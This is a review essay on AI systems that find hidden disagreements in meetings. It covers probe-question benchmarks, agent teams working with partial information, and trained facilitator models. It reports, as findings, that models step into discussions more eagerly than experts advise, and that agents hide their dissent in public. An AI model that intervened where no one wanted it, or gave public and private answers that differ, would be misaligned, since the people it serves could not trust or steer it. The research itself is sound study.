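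Recording acceptance explicitly helped a lot. With reasoning switched on, a DeepSeek model's sensitivity was 0.07 when it was given a list of proposals and 0.73 when the list also stated whether the user had accepted each one. Chen and colleagues then built a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the other side accepted it and when it applies. A separate check consults the ledger before the assistant does anything consequential. With the full conversation available, the ledger and check raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49.

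The ledger works much like the evidence and fact banks of a common ground tracker, except that it has to last for months. These experiments involved one user and one assistant, and a group would be harder. The ledger would need a separate entry for each member, or Owen's "yeah" would be recorded as Priya's agreement after the meeting. In real conversations, people also often accept proposals implicitly. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, users implicitly accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals and did not take up another 24%, and Chen and colleagues found that assistants treated the two cases similarly.

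### What a high score predicts for a real group

The question about Linda's dog mentions the person who missed something and the fact she missed. If six people discuss 20 facts in a meeting, there are 600 questions of the form "Does Maya think Priya knows this?" (6 × 5 × 20). A model that answered 97.5% of them correctly, matching the best FANToM score above, would still make 15 mistakes, perhaps more than there were real misunderstandings. Someone would also have to give it the list of facts.

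Benchmark conversations also make it clear who heard what. Kailey announces when she leaves and when she returns. RecToM relies on each benchmark's rules about what a character can observe. In a real meeting, Priya may be in her seat reading her email, and an observer has no rule for deciding whether she heard the date.

Even a perfect score on FANToM would not show that a model can handle the Torch case. Kailey lacks a fact because she was out of the room, which makes her more like a member of Stasser and Titus's groups than like the engineer. The lead and the engineer both heard every word, so a model that tracked only who was present would conclude that they shared the same information and miss the difference in their beliefs.

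A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model confuses what Maya thinks about Priya with what Priya thinks, even when a story spells out who saw what, it is unlikely to do better with a transcript that omits most of this information. A high score shows only that the model can answer the right question when someone asks it. Liu and colleagues' benchmark instead tests whether a model can identify that question from the conversation alone.

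## Asking questions whose answers reveal a disagreement

In the theory-of-mind tests above, researchers write the questions and a model answers them. In Liu and colleagues' *Illusion of Alignment*, a language model reads a conversation and writes multiple-choice questions about it, and each participant answers them separately. If two participants choose different options, they may have a hidden disagreement.

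### A formal model of what each person took away

Each participant *i* has three layers of context. The public profile *rᵢ* is what the others can see, such as the person's role and expertise. The private agenda *gᵢ* contains goals the person pursues without stating them. The tacit assumptions *aᵢ* are things the person considers too obvious to mention. Together with the transcript *u*, these determine how the person reads the outcome of the conversation. For an issue *ι* (the Greek letter iota), that reading is

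*cᵢ(ι) = C(ι; rᵢ, gᵢ, aᵢ, u)*

The value *cᵢ(ι)* is the commitment the person would make on that issue, and *C* stands for whatever process produces it. The group's hidden disagreements are the issues on which at least two people's readings differ:

*M = {ι : cᵢ(ι) ≠ cⱼ(ι) for some i and j}*

In the Torch case, one issue is what the engineer will study this week. The lead tacitly assumes that everyone knows the client's code runs on Lua, and so takes "Torch" to mean Lua Torch. The engineer tacitly assumes it means PyTorch. Because they read the same transcript differently, the issue belongs to *M*.

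This definition is simpler than those in epistemic logic because it leaves out what each person thinks the other believes, so it can't distinguish unnoticed divergence from withheld dissent. Liu and colleagues mostly mean unnoticed divergence. They describe a paradox in which people who knew of a disagreement would already have voiced it, while people who don't know of it can't report it. The directors of the struggling firms show that people who know of a disagreement often don't voice it.

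### A probe question for the Torch case

In Liu and colleagues' method, the model only proposes possible disagreements, and the participants' answers show whether they exist. A model that relied on the transcript alone would probably find no disagreement between the lead and the engineer, because the transcript contains only an instruction and an acceptance. The questions have fixed options, which make the answers easy to compare. With free text, somebody would have to judge whether "get comfortable with the framework" and "learn the library" mean the same thing.

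A good probe question for this case might be, "When you agreed that the engineer would learn Torch, what did you expect the engineer to be able to run by Friday?"

- A. A small program in the original Lua version of Torch
- B. A small program in PyTorch
- C. Nothing yet, because this week was only for reading

The lead would choose A and the engineer B. A worse question would be how well the engineer should know Torch, with options such as "well enough to fix bugs" and "well enough to add features". It is about the right word, but both people might choose "fix bugs" and still misunderstand each other.

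Choosing the answer options is a large part of the difficulty. In one experiment, models first picked the four expressions in a dialogue most likely to have several meanings, then wrote questions about them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right expressions about equally often (44% and 50%), but GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 9.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9%. GPT-5.4 tended to list general senses of a word, so both participants' readings fell under the same option.

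A question can also resolve the disagreement before anyone records it. An engineer who reads "the original Lua version" may remember how old the client's code is, realise what the lead meant, and choose A. The answers would then match and the system would report no disagreement, even though the question had prevented a mistake in the handover.

### Planting disagreements in artificial dialogues

To score models on this task, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write conversations with hidden disagreements. Their dataset, IoA-Suite, has 1,200 two-person dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing. Each is based on the title and abstract of a real publication. The dialogues cover six domains, including medicine, law and software engineering, and five kinds of task, such as planning and troubleshooting.

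GPT-5.4 first invented two participants and two to four points on which they unknowingly disagreed. At least one of these points concerned the meaning of a shared term. It then wrote the conversation, with a private thought before every remark. The participants could state their interpretations in these thoughts but not aloud. GPT-5.4 also graded its own dialogues, and the researchers discarded any that still lacked full marks after one rewrite.

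In one test dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, work at a firm whose software looks for insider trading. The software builds a graph of linked people and trades, and the two agree to "refresh the graph". Nina expects Leo to rerun the existing program on recent data, but Leo plans to change how the program builds the graph. They also agree to check the result on "the last two weeks". Nina means the cases the firm processed in the two weeks up to today, while Leo means the latest complete fortnight of trades.

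Two PhD students rated 60 of the test dialogues on a scale from 1 to 3. The dialogues averaged 2.39 for naturalness and 2.45 for how well they hid the disagreements. A 2 for hiding the disagreements means a careful listener might have stopped to ask for clarification, so some disagreements were easier to notice than GPT-5.4's full marks suggest.

### Simulated answers and the validity filter

Gemini 3 Flash played the participants. To answer as Nina, it received her profile, agenda, assumptions and private thoughts, but only Leo's public profile and what he had said aloud. Across five repeats for 30 dialogues, about 97% of the answers matched the most common one.

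Different answers can also result from a badly worded question. When the participants answered a question differently, GPT-5.4 therefore used everything known about both characters to check whether the difference was meaningful, whether it had stayed implicit in the conversation, and whether an earlier question had already revealed it. If the question passed, GPT-5.4 tried to match it to one of the planted disagreements.

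| Result for a question | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Answers differ, filter accepts it, matches a planted disagreement | Counts as correct |
| Answers differ, filter accepts it, matches nothing planted | Ignored |
| Answers are the same, or filter rejects it | Counts as wrong |

Precision excludes the ignored questions, and recall counts only the planted disagreements. For Nina and Leo's dialogue, Liu and colleagues' trained model generated five questions. Four revealed the four planted disagreements and the fifth was a repeat, so precision was 80%, recall 100% and F1 89%.

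GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions about the same dialogue and scored zero. Six did not split the participants, and three concerned differences that the filter marked as already visible. The other three revealed disagreements that nobody had planted, which don't count toward the score. This is an extreme case, but on average GPT-5.4 found 0.36 unplanted disagreements per dialogue and the trained model found 0.12, so excluding them puts GPT-5.4 at a small disadvantage.

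Liu and colleagues emphasise that no model decides whether the participants disagree. This is a strength of the method in a live meeting, but it is only narrowly true in the benchmark, because one model supplies the answers and another decides which differences count.

### How well existing models did

Liu and colleagues tested nine models, first by asking them to list the hidden disagreements (direct prompting) and then by asking them to write probe questions. They also gave three of the models the participants' agendas, assumptions and private thoughts to see how much this information would help. The table shows F1 for four of the nine models.

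| Model | Direct prompting | Probe questions | Probe questions with private context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 76.4% |

All nine models did better with probe questions, by 13.5 points on average. One likely reason is that a question can be useful even if the model hasn't identified which participant holds which view.

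GPT-5.4 asked 5.8 questions per dialogue and found 58% of the planted disagreements, with 45% precision. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 3.5 and found 40%, with 47% precision. Asking fewer questions therefore lowered Gemini's recall substantially and improved its precision only slightly.

Liu and colleagues suggest, based on the low scores, that general improvements in reasoning are unlikely to solve the problem. Testing nine models at one point in time is weak evidence for this. Stronger models have come out since they published the study in August 2026, but no results for those models on this benchmark seem to be available yet. The original nine include none of Anthropic's Claude models.

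### Training a small model to ask better questions

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, to write probe questions. In the first stage, it learned to imitate questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the training dialogues. The researchers kept only the questions that split the simulated participants and passed the filter.

The second stage used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on all 1,200 training dialogues. For each dialogue, the model wrote five sets of questions, and the simulated participants and filter gave each set an F1 score. Training then made the model more likely to produce the sets that scored above the average of the five and less likely to produce those that scored below it. If the five sets scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, training would make the last set more likely and the first less likely.

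If all five sets score zero, the model has nothing to learn from, which may be why the first stage matters so much. Reinforcement learning alone raised F1 from 28.0% to only 31.3%. Imitation alone raised it to 38.1% at best, even with all 1,200 dialogues. Using both raised it to 51.8%.

This was 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's score, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), and GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted disagreements. The result is impressive mainly because the trained model is so small.

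Training improved both the model's choice of what to ask about and the questions themselves. After training, the model found 451 planted disagreements that it had missed before. For 206 of these, it had asked nothing about the relevant part of the conversation. For the other 245, it had asked about the right part, but its question hadn't revealed the disagreement.

On the 300 test dialogues, the trained model wrote 1,336 questions, with these results:

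| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Revealed a new hidden disagreement | 684 |
| Participants gave the same answer | 234 |
| Repeated an earlier question | 157 |
| Difference was already visible in the conversation | 149 |
| Difference was not meaningful | 112 |

The method needed roughly two questions for each disagreement it found. A real group would have to answer all the questions, but could then ignore the 234 that produced identical answers. Of the 1,102 questions that participants answered differently, 62% revealed something new and only 10% produced a meaningless difference.

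### Eighteen real meetings

To test the method on people, Liu and colleagues recruited 43 participants from 18 working meetings, mostly about research or software. The meetings lasted 35 minutes on average, and the participants were already working together on the task. Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and the trained model each wrote a set of questions from each meeting's transcript. Participants answered all three sets without knowing which model wrote which.

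They then saw which questions had split the group and marked each of these as valid if it had revealed a genuine hidden disagreement that the meeting had not resolved, and invalid otherwise. In the main analysis, a question counted as valid if at least one participant marked it valid.

| | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one participant, per meeting | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
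| Confirmed by a majority, per meeting | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Confirmed by everyone, per meeting | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Pooled recall | 31.0% | 37.9% | 52.9% |
| Votes for best set of questions | 7 | 9 | 27 |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is statistically significant under all three rules. Under the main rule, the lead is 1.00 per meeting (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.67).

Requiring only one vote is defensible because the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who recognises the disagreement. But it also lets through questions that everyone else in the meeting thought were worthless. Even under the strictest rule, the trained model found more than one disagreement per meeting.

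The figure of 2.89 counts questions, some of which revealed the same disagreement. Across all the meetings, the three models produced 116 confirmed questions, which GPT-5.4 grouped into 87 distinct disagreements. Pooled recall is each model's share of those 87. The trained model found 46, or about 2.6 per meeting, and GPT-5.4 found 33, or about 1.8. Pooled recall is not true recall, because nobody knows how many disagreements all three models missed.

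These results are much more convincing than the benchmark scores because real people gave the answers and judged the questions. Still, a disagreement "the meeting did not resolve" could be about something the participants never discussed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the participants believed they had reached a consensus, but the study protocol doesn't include asking them whether they believed this. They also didn't follow the teams to see whether finding the disagreements prevented any failed handovers.

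The meetings also show that the benchmark only loosely predicts performance with people. On the benchmark's artificial dialogues, GPT-5.4's F1 was 21.5 points higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B's. In the meetings, GPT-5.4 produced 34 confirmed questions to Qwen3-8B's 30, and Qwen3-8B was slightly ahead when confirmation required everyone to agree. The trained model's results in the meetings were also far from GPT-5.4's, although the two had scored similarly on the benchmark.

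### What people disagreed about

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into six types. The examples in this table are from Maya, Owen and Priya's open day. The last column gives the trained model's recall on the artificial test dialogues.

| Type | Example | Artificial dialogues | Real meetings | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional: a term has different meanings | "Guests" includes or excludes children | 24.2% | 18.1% | 49.1% |
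| Referential: people have different instances in mind | "Last year's caterer", when there were two | 15.8% | 2.6% | 37.4% |
| Criterial: people apply different standards for success | "A good turnout" is 15 people or 40 | 23.3% | 31.9% | 65.4% |
| Scopal: people draw the limits of a task differently | "Catering" includes or excludes clearing up | 18.2% | 16.4% | 56.4% |
| Presuppositional: one person takes something for granted | Maya assumes the hall is already booked | 4.8% | 7.8% | 56.9% |
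| Procedural: people expect different methods | "Tell the neighbours" by leaflet or by email | 13.3% | 20.7% | 58.1% |

The two distributions look fairly similar apart from referential disagreements, which were much rarer in the real meetings. This is weaker support for the artificial dialogues than it seems, because the column for real meetings includes only disagreements that one of the three models found. Referential disagreements were the hardest type for the trained model, so they may look rarer partly because some were missed. The real teams may also have had kinds of disagreement that none of the models checked for.

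### Missing facts or weak theory of mind?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the large improvement with private context that the task is fundamentally one of theory of mind. But the planted disagreements are differences between the characters' private perspectives, so a model that can read both Nina's and Leo's assumptions can find many of the disagreements by comparing the two lists, which takes little theory of mind.

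The experiment therefore shows that the missing information would be enough, but it doesn't show how much of it a good reader could infer from the transcript. A comparison with people would help, but Liu and colleagues don't report how well people write probe questions for the same dialogues. If experienced managers also scored about 50%, the transcripts may not contain enough evidence, whereas a score of 80% would mean the models were missing something that people can see.

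The trained model improved by 24 points without receiving any extra facts about the test dialogues, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. It may have learned to infer what people leave unsaid, and it may also have learned what kinds of disagreement GPT-5.4 tends to plant. Its success in real meetings suggests that it learned more than GPT-5.4's tendencies.

A third ability is thinking of two interpretations that would lead to different actions. In another test dialogue, two colleagues at an investment firm agree to run an "internal pilot". One means a simulated portfolio and the other means investing the firm's own money. The trained model missed the disagreement, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of private context, since nothing in the transcript indicates either meaning.

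But a model can ask "Will the pilot use real money?" without knowing what either colleague thinks, as long as it knows that some finance pilots use real money and others are simulated. GPT-5.4 did ask what the pilot would produce, and both simulated participants chose the option that began "A seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy". That option covered both interpretations, because a seeded portfolio can mean one that starts with the firm's money, while a shadow strategy is simulated. Separate options for real and simulated money might have revealed the disagreement, and GPT-5.4 would have needed no more information to write them.

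So the obstacle probably differs between cases. For the Torch case and the pilot, a model can write a good question from general knowledge, though that isn't enough to tell who believes what. If Maya and Owen use "the usual place" for two different halls, a model could ask which hall they mean, but it would need local knowledge to offer the right options.

### Could a question create the difference it finds?

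Suppose somebody asks Maya and Owen whether the open day's raffle should have one large prize or several small ones. Neither has thought about it before. Both have to choose, and if they choose differently, the system records a split. Did they have a hidden disagreement before the question?

If people with no opinion choose at random among three options, two people will differ 67% of the time. In a group of three, at least two will differ 89% of the time, and in a group of five, 99%. A split is therefore weaker evidence of a real disagreement in a larger group, unless the participants also confirm that the difference matters.

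Liu and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the order of the questions and options. For about 93% of questions, random shuffling did not change whether the question split the participants. But these participants were simulated and had detailed written assumptions to answer from, so real people may be less consistent. When Marti and colleagues asked people the same simple question twice, 12% of the answers changed.

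The wording might matter more than the order. Liu and colleagues publish ten questions from the trained model, about two dialogues. In all ten, option A fits the first participant's job and option B fits the second's, and the simulated participants answer accordingly. For example, Nina, whose users are analysts, chooses options about analysts, and Leo chooses options about the structure of the graph. A language model playing a product manager could choose the option that sounds most like a product manager, even if the real Nina and Leo would both have said "either is fine".

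This would be easy to check with dialogues in which the participants really agree, but every dialogue in IoA-Suite contains at least two planted disagreements. So nobody knows how often the method would divide a group that had no hidden disagreement. The low number of meaningless splits in the benchmark is only partly reassuring, because the filter was applied to characters who were known to differ.

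In a real meeting, the best protection is to have the participants confirm the disagreement. A designer could add an option such as "we didn't decide this", which is missing from all ten of the trained model's published questions. The system could also include a few questions about points the group had clearly settled, and ask important questions again later in different words. If people contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they disagree with each other, the disagreement is probably not real. These additions would make the questionnaire longer, so they would suit decisions where a mistake would be serious.

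A difference can be useful even if the question created it. If Maya and Owen will have to choose the raffle prizes next week, learning now that their preferences differ saves them time. But the difference shouldn't count as evidence that they misunderstood each other.

### Teams of AI agents and HiddenBench

Probe questions can also help language models that work together. One test uses HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. Each agent has one fact that the others lack, such as that a dam is about to release water or that a fire is blocking a supply truck. Together, these separate facts rule out two of the three destinations, but the information that all four agents have makes one of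 those two look best.

Across 15 models, groups of agents that had to pool their facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts but had failed to share them.

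Liu and colleagues let teams of Qwen3-8B agents discuss each HiddenBench task and then answer probe questions. When their answers differed, the agents discussed the difference for another round. The teams solved 16 of the 65 tasks with ordinary discussion, 18 with questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B, 22 with questions from GPT-5.4 and 23 with questions from the trained model. The trained and untrained models triggered extra rounds equally often, so extra discussion alone doesn't explain the difference in their results. With the trained model's questions, teams of GPT-5.4 agents improved from 43 tasks to 48. On a set of 148 programming tasks, Qwen3-8B teams solved five more.

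These gains are modest, and a simpler method may work better for this kind of problem, because looking for places where members differ is an indirect way to find out what each of them knows. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. The two studies used different models and sets of tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

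### Dissent that people are keeping to themselves

Someone who has privately decided that the 14th is a bad date can easily answer a probe question about it, but whether they answer honestly depends on who will see the answer. In Liu and colleagues' meetings, participants learned which questions had split the group. In a group of two, each person can then tell that the other answered differently, so someone who kept quiet to avoid an argument has the same reason to pick the answer least likely to start one. Nobody asked the participants whether they had already known about the disagreements, so the study can't show how many they had withheld.

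Closed questions may also miss dissent that people would voice in a conversation. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as favourable, an employee rated a theme favourably and later voiced a substantial concern about it. The ratings may still have been sincere, since a person can rate something highly and have a concern about it. Employees also softened their concerns in the interviews, so the interviews may have understated the problem too.

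Better language models won't remove this limit. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) point out in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* that even perfectly accurate processing of a worker's message can't recover what the worker chose to leave out. In their mathematical model, two workers with conflicting interests report to an AI assistant. Giving the workers project information only after they report can keep their factual reports honest in cases where giving it earlier would not. By analogy, a chair might collect answers to probe questions before showing anyone the results or the manager's preference.

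Timing could matter for another reason, which is that people may come to believe what they say in public. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied this in AI agents, which they could question privately after every round of discussion. They modelled a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few members are right. Let *c* be how often a member who disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public, and let *a* be how often such a member then adopts the majority's view in private. Let *γ* be the net rate at which openly voiced dissent corrects people. In each round, the number of members who are right is multiplied by

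*1 − ca + (1 − c)γ*

The correct minority grows only if this is greater than 1, which requires

*c < γ / (γ + a)*

For example, with *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the group can recover only if dissenters go along with the majority less than 55% of the time. If nobody adopts a view just because they stated it (*a* = 0), the group can recover unless dissenters always withhold their views.

In experiments with nine language models on hidden-profile tasks, discussion helped less the further a team was above its own threshold. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, discussion became more helpful for only one of four models. The other three already gave the same answers in private as in public, so asking them privately would have revealed no dissent. If people also talk themselves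 into the majority's view, asking a probe question halfway through a meeting will reveal more dissent than asking it at the end.

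## What happens when an AI intervenes in a discussion

Suppose an AI system infers that Priya may oppose the 14th. It could ask her privately, ask the whole group whether the date still suits everyone, or wait to see whether she brings it up. Asking privately would leave Maya and Owen unaware of any objection unless Priya then told them, asking the group might embarrass her, and if the system waits, Maya might book the hall before Priya speaks up.

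The system also has to choose what kind of thing to say. It could ask a probe question, as in Liu and colleagues' method, or suggest topics to review, as Kim and Shah's system did. It could also summarise the discussion, remind a quiet member to contribute, argue against an emerging consensus, or write a statement on the group's behalf.

### Choosing when to speak

Language models seem inclined to intervene too often. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, showed six-comment excerpts from discussions to experts in computational social science and to six open-weight models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts were cautious, while the models were much more willing to intervene. The study did not test whether intervening would have improved the discussions, so it shows that the models differ from the experts, not that they are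 wrong.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tried to control this with a threshold. Their facilitator watched groups of three people discuss a hiring decision in a text chat. After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

| Intervention | What raises its score |
|---|---|
| Summarise the discussion | People are discussing several attributes at once |
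| Nudge a quiet member | Someone has said nothing of substance while the others talked |
| Play devil's advocate for another option | The group agrees quickly and nobody objects |

In some groups each member had a private assistant, in others one assistant addressed everybody, and the rest had no assistant. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

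### An AI facilitator in a hiring task

The 414 participants faced a hidden profile like Stasser and Titus's. For each of three candidates, everyone saw the same four attributes, and each member saw two more that nobody else saw. The facilitator didn't have the attributes, so it couldn't give away the answer.

Groups with a facilitator chose the best candidate 56.5% of the time (26 of 46 groups, in both versions), compared with 32.6% (15 of 46) for groups without one. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so this is good evidence that the facilitator helped real people succeed at the task.

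It's less clear why the assistant helped. Members sharing more of what only they knew doesn't seem to fully explain it, because groups did equally well with private or shared assistants, but only the shared assistant increased this sharing by a statistically significant amount. Each group held six private facts about the best candidate. On average, groups without an assistant mentioned 1.7 of them, groups with private assistants 1.9, and groups with a shared assistant 2.3.

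Another possibility is that the facilitator made groups more likely to agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a single holdout made the group fail. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and for a given amount of talk they sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from holdouts joining a correct majority. If the majority were wrong, the same effect would suppress a useful objection.

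The comparison groups received no messages, so the experiment also can't show whether GPT-5's timing and wording mattered. A fixed reminder to share private information might have worked just as well.

### Friction as resistance to a claim

Córdova and colleagues' facilitator responds to patterns in the conversation, whereas Obiso and colleagues propose choosing what to raise based on the members' beliefs. They use "epistemic friction" to mean a person's resistance to accepting a new claim, which may not be visible at all, while Sarkar and colleagues used "friction" to mean a visible disturbance in a conversation.

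Let *Bₐ* be the set of worlds that person *a* considers possible, and let *E* be the worlds that fit the evidence. For a claim *φ*,

*alignment = |{w in Bₐ where φ is true} ∩ E| / |Bₐ|*

*friction = 1 − alignment*

Suppose Priya considers ten scenarios possible, all consistent with the evidence, and the 14th works out in only one of them. Her friction with "the 14th is a good date" is 0.9. If the 14th works out in every scenario Maya and Owen consider possible, each of them has a friction of 0 with that statement.

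Obiso and colleagues turn this into a procedure for resolving disagreements. It calculates each person's friction with each claim, selects the claims where at least one person's friction is above a threshold, and ranks them by average friction. Starting with the highest, it either adds evidence or rewords the claim. It then updates everyone's beliefs and repeats these steps until the average friction across all claims and people is no higher than the threshold.

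Averaging is a poor way to find hidden disagreement because it understates a lone member's objection. The average friction for the 14th is only 0.3, so a claim that all three members find moderately doubtful, at 0.5 each, would rank above it. With a threshold of 0.4, the procedure could stop while Priya was still just as opposed. Ranking claims by how much the members disagree would work better.

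The version for the Weights Task also counts a missing view as friction. It measures alignment as the cosine between a person's list of block weights and the new claim, so if the person has no view about the yellow block, a claim about its weight has a cosine of 0 and therefore a friction of 1.

### Training a model to slow a group down

Once an AI has chosen which claim to raise, it must decide what to say about it. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) train a language model to make a group re-examine its beliefs. Using only the conversation so far, the model should identify a "frictive state", where members hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task, and then prompt them to check the evidence without giving away the answer.

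In one training example from the Weights Task, a participant suggests that all the blocks weigh multiples of ten grams. In the preferred intervention, the AI asks "should we double-check the increments of ten assumption?" and adds that the purple block may not fit. In the rejected one, it suggests that the weights may follow no pattern and could be, for example, 10, 15 and 25.

All the weights are multiples of ten, including the purple block at 30, so even the preferred intervention casts doubt on something true. This may do no harm if the group weighs the block again, but the example shows that an intervention can score well for provoking thought while pointing away from the right answer.

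### The training objective

Let *x* be the conversation, *φ* a description of the frictive state, and *f* an intervention. In theory there are two models: *q* writes *φ* after reading *x*, and *p* writes *f* after reading both. A third, *r*, is a fixed reference model. The objective is

*min over q, max over p: E[P(f ≻ φ | x) − β KL(p ‖ r) + β KL(q ‖ r)]*

*P(f ≻ φ | x)* is the probability that an expert would rather make the intervention than leave the frictive state as it is. Training *p* raises this probability and training *q* lowers it, which pushes *q* towards conflicts that a generic remark wouldn't resolve. The KL terms measure how far each model has moved from *r*, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. Their signs differ because one model maximises the expression and the other minimises it.

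For a given *φ*, the best *p* is

*p(f | φ, x) = r(f | φ, x) × exp(P(f ≻ φ | x) / β) / Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose *r* gives two interventions equal probability, *P* is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and *β* is 0.5. The first then becomes *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the second.

Nobody can calculate *Z* in practice, because it covers every possible intervention. Nath and colleagues therefore derive a loss that needs only pairs of interventions, a preferred one *f⁺* and a rejected one *f⁻*. It trains a single model, *p*:

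*L = [1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′)]²*

*ΔR = log[p(f⁺ | φ, x) / r(f⁺ | φ, x)] − log[p(f⁻ | φ, x) / r(f⁻ | φ, x)]*

*ΔR* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred intervention. *ΔR′* is the same quantity without *φ*, so the model also learns to respond well when it has only the conversation. If *β* is 0.25 and training doubles the probability of *f⁺* and halves that of *f⁻*, with and without *φ*, each term is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.09. The loss reaches zero when the two terms add up to 4 and rises again beyond that, so training doesn't keep widening the gap between the two probabilities indefinitely.

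### The preference data and results

People rarely make remarks of this kind, averaging about 3.5 per group in DeliData's card-puzzle discussions. Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read excerpts, describe the frictive states, write candidate interventions and score them out of 10. This produced 68,618 training pairs for the card puzzle and 56,698 for simulated Weights Task conversations. Many of the card-puzzle pairs were made by swapping in equivalent cards. Two people judged 50 pairs from each task, with a kappa of 0.92 for the cards and 0.58 for the weights.

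The researchers compared their method with four others, all applied to the same small model, Llama 3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the highly rated interventions. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a second model to predict the ratings. DPO and IPO train the model directly on the pairs, using different losses. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each model's interventions over those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

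| Method | Card puzzle | Weights Task, simulated | Weights Task, real transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| IPO | 70.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| Frictional framework | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |

The framework's lead over DPO on the real transcripts is well within the margin of error, but its other leads over DPO are larger. Both parts of the loss, *ΔR* and *ΔR′*, seem to matter. On the card puzzle, an automatic scorer scored the full version's interventions higher than IPO's 80% of the time, but only 54% when the researchers left out either part.

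These results show what automatic judges prefer, and GPT-4o had also written and rated the training examples. No group, human or simulated, received any of the interventions being compared.

### How simulated groups responded

Groups don't always take an intervention as intended. In the card puzzle, people test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. If the cards show D, A, 4 and 7, they should turn over only A and 7. Suppose a group plans to turn over A and 4, and an AI advises checking an odd number. The group may add 7 but keep 4, which is still wrong.

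*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* tested the trained models on simulated groups, with copies of GPT-4o mini playing the participants. Each task had 50 ten-turn conversations. In a second, resistant condition, the researchers told the participants to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. The first number in each pair is for the ordinary condition and the second is for the resistant one.

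| Method | Card solutions correct | Weights Task: propositions in the final common ground | Weights Task: share of common ground that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% / 28.3% | 4.3 / 3.9 | 12.4% / 9.9% |
| PPO | 40.9% / 38.2% | 3.8 / 5.2 | 7.0% / 13.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% / 39.1% | 3.8 / 4.2 | 14.0% / 6.2% |
| DPO | 41.8% / 42.8% | 5.7 / 5.8 | 16.6% / 8.4% |
| Frictional framework | 48.5% / 52.6% | 5.1 / 8.3 | 7.1% / 7.8% |

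The framework did best on the card task. In the ordinary Weights Task, groups with the DPO model agreed on slightly more propositions than groups with the framework, but the share of those propositions that were wrong was more than twice as high.

Oddly, groups with the framework's model did better when told *not* to act on its advice. The researchers suggest that participants built up agreement by repeatedly restating and refining the same claims. GPT-4o mini may also have followed the instruction only loosely. Either way, it's unclear how much the advice contributed to the gains. The reported scores also cover only groups with an intervention agent, so they show which agent was best but not whether having one was better than having none.

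The opposite risk is that a group accepts bad advice. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) trains the AI participants instead of the adviser. The method compares a participant's response to a suggestion with its response when told the suggestion won't help, and penalises large differences. In simulations, this improved common ground on average. People in a meeting won't have had this training, so a confident but mistaken adviser could do more damage there.

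### Disagreement as a trigger

In the simulated groups, the agent spoke on every turn, which would quickly become tiresome in a real meeting. *Exploring Disagreement as a Dialogue Policy* (Bradford, 2026) describes a plan to compare two rules for when an AI should speak. The first has it intervene every seven utterances, because five seemed too frequent and ten too far apart. The second has it intervene when a language model detects a disagreement.

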